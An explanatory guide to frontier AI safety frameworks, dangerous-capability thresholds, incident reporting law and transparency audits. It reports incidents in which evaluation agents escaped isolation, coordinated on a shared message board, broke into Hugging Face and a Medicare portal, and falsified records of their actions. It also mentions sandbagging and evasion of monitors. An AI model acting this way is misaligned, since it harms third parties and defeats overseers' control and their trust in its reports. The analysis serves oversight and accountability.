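A *threat model* describes who would do what with a model, and how harm would follow. OpenAI divides biological weapon development into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests how much a model helps at each. A threat model can also identify obstacles that a model's help would not remove. For example, an attacker building a nuclear weapon would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

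OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each danger. A model at *High* significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at *Critical* opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

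OpenAI measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did. This fixed baseline is better than comparing each model with its predecessor, as many system cards do, because small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

Self-improvement is harder to define. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that the threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for computing power, so a model could meet the threshold under one reading but not the other.

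A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it raises productivity about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two tests for the Critical threshold is that the model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The acceleration would have been under way for months before the company could confirm it. The other test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but has no numerical threshold.

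### When and how to test

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends what its models can do, even if only staff will use it. It tests again after a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Smaller models derived from one that fell below the High threshold are normally exempt.

The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

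Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below these scores, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that no further action is needed. If it goes above them, the group can accept that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The final finding is a "holistic judgment". Readers want cutoffs that are set in advance, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives the indicative threshold for any test.

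Most of the triggers for testing concern release. The weakness of this became clear in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Preparedness Framework allows for tests during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, but a company that underestimates its model will see no reason to test it early.

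Testing more often can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Under OpenAI's Governance Framework, the company decides every six months whether its European reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a stronger model within a month.

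### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways harm could happen. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and an "efficacy threshold" they must meet.

Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model won't give dangerous help even under attack, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that acts harmfully of its own accord, it can argue that:

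- the model cannot carry out such tasks alone
- it has good values
- it follows instructions
- people and other AI systems oversee it effectively
- its permissions leave it no way to do harm

One convincing argument is enough for each route to harm. The first argument on the second list fails for a model with Astra's abilities, so the assessment relies more on alignment, oversight and containment.

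OpenAI then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't define "sufficiently". Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of its risks and compares them with "acceptable levels" that it doesn't publish. It does commit to recording why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, which would be more informative to an outsider than the verdict alone.

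OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. But if every company judged only the risk it added, the total could keep rising even though each added little. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

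### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the residual risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. The only formal check inside the company is the board, which oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse them.

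Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy requires regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report.

### A rule that an outsider could check

Risk managers in banking and other industries use two kinds of measure that would make these judgements easier to check. A *key risk indicator* measures danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how strong the safeguards are. Together they form an if-then rule. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the company may go ahead only if the control indicator has reached its own threshold. The company should set the control threshold so that the residual risk stays within its risk tolerance.

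Here is a complete pair for cybersecurity. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Part of the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage |
| Risk tolerance | A chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Key risk indicator | Number of software flaws, out of 40 disclosed after the model's training data ended, for which it writes a working exploit without human help. Testers use a version that does not refuse, a published harness and a fixed computing budget |
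| Trigger | 8 or more out of 40 |
| Key control indicator | Share of an outside team's attempts that get a working exploit out of the model with all its safeguards on |
| Required value | A 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.5 per cent or less |
| If the safeguards fall short | No access for anyone outside the company until a new test meets the required value |

The 0.5 per cent comes from the risk tolerance. Suppose the company expects 200 determined attempts at misuse a year and thinks that one success in 1,000 would lead to a billion-dollar attack. If 0.5 per cent of the attempts succeed, the yearly risk of such an attack is about 200 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

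Suppose a model solves 11 of the 40 flaws, which triggers the rule. The outside team makes 600 attempts, all of which fail. By the 3/n approximation, the upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent, and the company may release the model. One success in 600 attempts would raise the bound to about 0.8 per cent, and the company would have to wait. If the company expected 400 attempts at misuse a year, it would have to halve the required value to 0.25 per cent, and the team would need 1,200 failures in a row.

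An outsider could still dispute the inputs, especially the guess that one success in 1,000 leads to disaster. But the dispute would be about a particular number, and others would notice if anyone changed the rule after seeing the results.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds and efficacy thresholds would form such pairs if the company published their values. xAI did publish numbers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest in less than half of the cases in a test called MASK. Outsiders could check both thresholds if they had the same questions. The second is precise but lax, because a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass.

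### The current texts side by side

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe versions from 2025, so look for later ones before relying on them.

| Framework | Domains | Threshold wording, in brief | Safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research | Help with existing weapons; help with novel ones; AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Risk reports assess the safeguards in place and the remaining risk | Anthropic's management, with briefings to the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
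| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; self-improvement | High: significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. Critical: opens a new one | High: before release. Critical: during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified a standard | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers, except for manipulation, which has none yet | No deployment while residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" | As above; the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees for the EU |
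| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | The same weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Enough help to an attacker to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security matched to each level; a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | High: significant help towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: uniquely enables one | High: no release. Critical: stop development | Senior leadership |
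| xAI: Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | The two numerical limits above | Refusal training and filters | Staff assigned as risk owners |

A single word in these thresholds can decide whether a model meets them. Meta's Critical level applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might not qualify if a rival's model could do the same. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control requires that a model can "reliably" evade detection. When told to carry out sabotage, Astra could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI decides whether that and Astra's undetected sandbagging amount to "reliably", and it describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

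### Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap

Anthropic's first policy relied on if-then rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Such a rule works only if the company can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite that judgment, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

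Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which it presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new version made two kinds of publication central.

The first is the risk report, which must quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. It describes what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and which safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall risk. Version 3.0 set an interval of three to six months between reports. Version 3.3, of May 2026, refined the rules for updates between regular reports when a single model changes the assessment. Version 3.4 has separate provisions on a report's scope, contents, procedures and redactions, and on external review.

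This wider scope lets a risk report account for an old model that has become riskier because people have found new ways to use it. Its readers should first check whether "quantify" means giving a probability or only using words such as "very low", as Anthropic's system cards do.

The second publication is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of detailed, public, non-binding goals for Anthropic's own safety work. Anthropic updates the list as it meets or changes the goals. On 2 April, five weeks after introducing the list, it reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither achievement shows that any risk has fallen, and outsiders cannot read the internal report. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals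 for the projects, and readers should learn more from these.

### OpenAI's cyber levels, from High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are the best public example of the procedure in use, because the company's models crossed both within seven months.

A model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It can do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is at Critical if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also at Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

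At High, the framework requires strong security for the model, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "Critical standard". The framework describes safeguards for High in a long appendix but describes none for Critical, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

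In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It gave the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as a precaution. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to block them, and checked for abuse afterward. It strengthened these safeguards with each release. For GPT-5.6, also rated High, it added detectors that monitor the model's internal activity.

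On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI gave the firm rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but that test involves exploiting known flaws, and OpenAI worried that some of the material was in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

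Expert-led tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes only a few. OpenAI either relied on further evidence or chose the more cautious rating, and both would be reasonable. Because it published no score that would settle whether the threshold was met, readers can follow its reasoning but can't reproduce the rating.

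OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause harm: people could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent is still far too many to rely on refusals alone, so OpenAI also uses classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities.

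For the second route, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates its workloads from the internet. It reports that it initially restricted the use of Astra models before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents.

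OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a published control indicator. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The time limits are specific enough to check, but a reader would also need to know what share of real violations the detectors catch.

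OpenAI only partly halted development, although its framework requires a halt at the Critical level. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it rated Astra Critical, it considered the new safeguards sufficient for release. But it had not published a Critical standard in the framework, so outsiders had no preset standard to compare the safeguards with.

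A revised framework could supply that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI promised in its own post to "evolve" the document but gave no date. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. This addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but it is an explanatory post, and OpenAI does not appear to have released a version 3 of the framework with it.

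CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, and that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI rated the model Critical, as it did Astra. This is the framework's highest level, so a later model that is better at hacking would have no further threshold to cross.

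## Checking the emergency procedures

Companies apply the thresholds in a safety framework before they train or release a model. They also need a procedure for the day a model does something harmful or gets out of control. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the RAISE Act will do so too from January 2027. Neither law sets out what the procedure must contain. To be usable, it has to answer six questions:

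- What counts as an incident?
- Who detects incidents, and who decides how serious they are?
- Who can cut off access to a model or halt its training?
- How do staff contain the model?
- Whom does the company tell, and by when?
- What ends the emergency, and who approves the restart?

Companies have a good reason to keep some containment measures secret, because an attacker could plan around them. This doesn't justify withholding the rest of their emergency procedures, since an attacker gains very little from knowing which manager can stop a training run or how long the company can wait before warning a victim.

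### What four companies publish

Section 2.6 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's incident procedure in about two pages. The full procedure is in an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

OpenAI says the plan has a broad scope and uses "definitions optimized for operational decision-making". It doesn't publish those definitions, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent that reaches the internet without permission but harms nobody counts as an incident. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents and doesn't explain which plan applies when the attacker is its own model.

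The section is most specific about detection. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, its employees, user complaints, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. The internal plan sets out how staff decide whether the event qualifies, how severe it is and which teams to notify. OpenAI publishes no severity levels or time limits for these steps.

The summary is much vaguer about authority. "Response teams" investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it, but OpenAI doesn't say who may halt training. The company promises to find the root cause, then work on longer-term solutions, and to hold a retrospective "if needed". It gives no test for when the emergency is over.

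OpenAI says it will determine whether the law requires an external report, gather information from the investigation and remediation, and report within the deadline. Some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours, by which time an investigation has barely begun, so the company needs someone with the authority to send an incomplete report.

OpenAI plans to fill some of these gaps. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart, which suggests that these rights were unclear in July. It is also developing triggers for escalation, such as an attempt by a model to get around its boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents. Publishing the triggers would make it much clearer what counts as an incident.

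Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers its duties under SB 53 in separate compliance documents, which are the place to look for its legally required incident procedure. The policy includes a plan to improve detection, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The logs would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but the AI systems searching them may be unreliable.

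Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An accident with a model below those levels would not meet that condition.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, commits to safety drills in which staff rehearse their response to an invented incident. A drill can reveal that the person on call doesn't know they are allowed to stop a run. Outsiders would learn more if the company published the date and scenario of each drill, how long staff took to contain the problem, and what they changed afterwards.

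### Legal definitions and deadlines

California and New York use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. It appears in both AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and the New York State Senate text. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives New York's deadlines. The European column follows the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, which uses the term "serious incident".

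| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | (1) Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. (2) Harm from a catastrophic risk. (3) Loss of control that causes death or injury. (4) A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same four | A model's involvement in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
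| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | When it becomes aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
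| Later reports | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The American definition mostly covers harm that has already happened. If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, SB 53 would require a report only if someone was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. Under the European Code, the company would have five days to report the theft. Only the fourth American category, deception, covers a warning sign, and the developer must judge whether the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

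All the deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company with poor monitoring can stay within the law for months. New York and the EU limit this problem by not letting a company wait until it is certain. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU's two-day deadline also applies when a company reasonably suspects that its model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

The American reports can be very short. They contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and a note of whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, but officials will publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a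 lot to keep the companies anonymous.

A company may also fear that a report will be used against it. The European Commission has tried to reduce that fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and placed the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. The agents exploited flaws in a shared internal software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

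| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Early event | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on the shared service. Others join in |
| 26 May | Missed detection | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Missed detection | A security alert leads responders to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
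| 5–6 July | Partial containment | After the shared service fails, responders find that agents had gained administrator-level control. They take it offline and put up a rebuilt version |
| 7–8 July | Restart | Hacking evaluations resume. Within a day, agents are on the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Main event | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Publication by the victim | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
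| 19 July | Detection | An alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems starts the full investigation. OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Link and containment | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | Publication | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | Further containment | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, including one copy it finds later |
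| 26 August | Full publication | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

OpenAI had enough information to act long before the attack. An alert on 27 June led its responders to the agents' improvised message board two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. After the second alert, OpenAI's incident-response leaders still didn't understand why the communication between agents mattered. The company says this was partly because the behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Having two separate response plans would make that confusion more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

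The eventual detection owed a lot to luck. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the 19 July alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems while investigating, and KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection.

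Containment was also slow on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read hundreds of stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that ran the shared service. If staff had applied OpenAI's later 30-minute limit, they would have stopped the agents by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the limit would have helped only if staff had recognised the alert as critical, and they had not recognised how serious the June alert was.

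Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law is not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had reported a death or injury, so only the deception category could have applied.

The case for applying SB 53's provision on deception became stronger sixteen days after the hearing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check them. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of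 the records the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking, not deception. The state could still decide that the falsified records did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The European rules fit the attack better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, was involved, and the Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. If OpenAI became aware of the model's involvement on 20 July, an initial report would have been due by 25 July. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face and the maker of the shared software but mentions no report to a public authority. It may still have filed one, since such reports need not be public.

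OpenAI was quick to tell Hugging Face, on the day it made the connection, and the public, a day later. However, early accounts are often wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype never intended for release. It also wrote that the agents were seeking the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

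The emergency response is hard to check independently because Wijk and colleagues' work did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. Almost all the evidence on how the procedure performed therefore comes from OpenAI, although much of it is unflattering to the company.

METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A good log would have shown the same people both the May observations and the June alert. In August, OpenAI itself called on California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

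### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this later, in August, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore reported the access 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on which day in August that was. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day deadline in every case, and met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on 26 August or later. These deadlines are used here only for comparison, because New York's law was not in force and unauthorised access without injury or catastrophic damage would not normally meet the American definition.

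OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for telling a system's owner that OpenAI's agents have entered it. OpenAI promises to consider whether outreach is "advisable", even when no law requires it. The company told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so a general practice of waiting does not explain the delay with Australia. A published deadline, such as 72 hours after the company first suspects its agents, would let owners change passwords and check their records sooner.

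The larger problem in this case is that OpenAI took about two months to notice the access, and earlier reporting would not have solved it. None of the three legal deadlines starts to run until the developer at least suspects an incident. Readers need the dates of both the event and its discovery to judge whether detection is improving. The American forms include "the date of the critical safety incident" but not the date of discovery.

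### Who decided on the training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 after incidents of this kind. These pauses show that the companies can stop work when they want to, but outsiders can count on a similar pause next time only if a published rule requires it.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with any models derived from it. Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks requires a halt after an incident, and the company presented this one as part of its response to the attack, so it appears to have been management's choice.

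On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. Its published Preparedness Framework may have required this, since it calls for a halt at the Critical level and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at that level. But the halt was only partial, and OpenAI had published no standard for ending a halt at the Critical level. Even if the framework prompted the pause, management decided what it covered and how long it lasted.

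The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Again, no published rule on incidents required a pause. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it did not say what evidence would be enough.

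In its August technical report, OpenAI says it intends to set "intervention thresholds" for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, which could turn such decisions into rules. Depending on severity, staff would contain the problem immediately, fix it during training or fix it before the next run. If OpenAI published the thresholds, outsiders could compare its response to an incident with the response the thresholds required.

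Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its policy no longer contains a pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate, and its current plans for dangerous capabilities consist mainly of protections, monitoring and reports. This pause therefore appears to have been management's choice rather than a policy requirement.

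Anthropic argues for keeping that discretion in its policy, saying that if one company stops to work on safety while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research. This is a serious objection to a long pause based on what a model might be able to do. It is much weaker when a company's own agents have broken into someone else's systems, because stopping them protects the victim whatever the rivals do. A company could commit to stopping any run whose agents enter an outside system without permission, and to restarting it only after a named executive has approved written evidence that the escape route is closed. This rule would disrupt development far less than a general halt, and outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

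## Finding what has been left out

A long system card can still omit a result the reader needs, and the gap is easy to miss when reading straight through. Readers are more likely to notice it if they list in advance what a complete document would contain, then look for each item and record where it appears or that it is missing.

### How to audit a document

The right checklist depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can use the lists of required contents in SB 53 and the RAISE Act to check whether a company has met its legal duties, and the company's own safety framework to see which tests it said it would run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, uses a list drawn from the EU's Code of Practice. The broadest list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 questions with published definitions. The reader can also compare the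 card with the one for the company's previous model, since any result missing from the new one needs an explanation.

The auditor also needs a rule on which documents count. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 entries, each a language model or a group of variants, against 24 of the Index's questions. All 24 concern pretraining, the main stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They accepted the developer's technical report, model card, code and dataset notes, and rejected third-party descriptions and guesses about usual practice. They counted an older model's documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied. For each question they recorded what the developer had disclosed, where, and why it did or didn't earn the point.

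Islam and Zaman gave only ones and zeros, and some of the zeros hid real information. Several developers, for example, had published their hours of processor time but not enough detail to earn the point for computing power. A third mark, "partly disclosed", keeps such cases visible. Here is how a few lines of an audit of GPT-6 Astra might look:

| Question | Mark | Evidence | Where else to look |
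|---|---|---|---|
| How much data did OpenAI train the model on? | Absent | The card describes the data in general terms and gives no quantities | The public summary of training data that EU law requires |
| What has changed in the card since release? | Disclosed | Change log, with entries for 9 and 22 September | Saved copies of the page |
| Who outside the company tested the model? | Disclosed | The card names Gray Swan, among others | The testers' own reports |
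| What test result would put a model at Critical? | Partly disclosed | The framework describes the level in words but gives no scores | A later version of the framework |
| How well does the monitoring work? | Partly disclosed | OpenAI has published response times but not the share of violations its monitors catch | OpenAI's later posts on monitoring |

"Absent" means only that the auditor didn't find the information in the listed documents. The company may have run the test without publishing the result. Some items also need a fourth mark, "not applicable", because a bioweapons test, for example, is irrelevant to a model that only sorts photographs.

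Searching with an AI agent can help before marking anything absent. The Index tested this on six companies, and the agent found useful information that the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, on average. It missed things they had found on 8, and some of its finds only looked relevant, so a person has to check them. A second person should also mark the list without seeing the first set of marks, because even the Index's trained scorers disagreed on about one decision in ten.

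The record should show which items changed, because a total can stay the same while information disappears. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases. The score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two unusually open models, both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3's documentation had gained three items and lost three, including the computing power used in the final training run. None of the 41 entries met the requirement on overlap between training data and test material. Readers would need that information to judge contamination.

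### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large general models that people adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions to score 13 companies that make them, based on one leading model from each. Of these questions, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The other 36 cover who uses the model afterwards, how the company monitors it and what rules apply.

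Each question is worth one point, with no partial credit. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and discussed their disagreements. The companies then saw their draft scores and could respond, and their responses raised the average by almost 10 points. A company that didn't have the information could still earn the point by explaining this and naming whoever did, such as its cloud provider.

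| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
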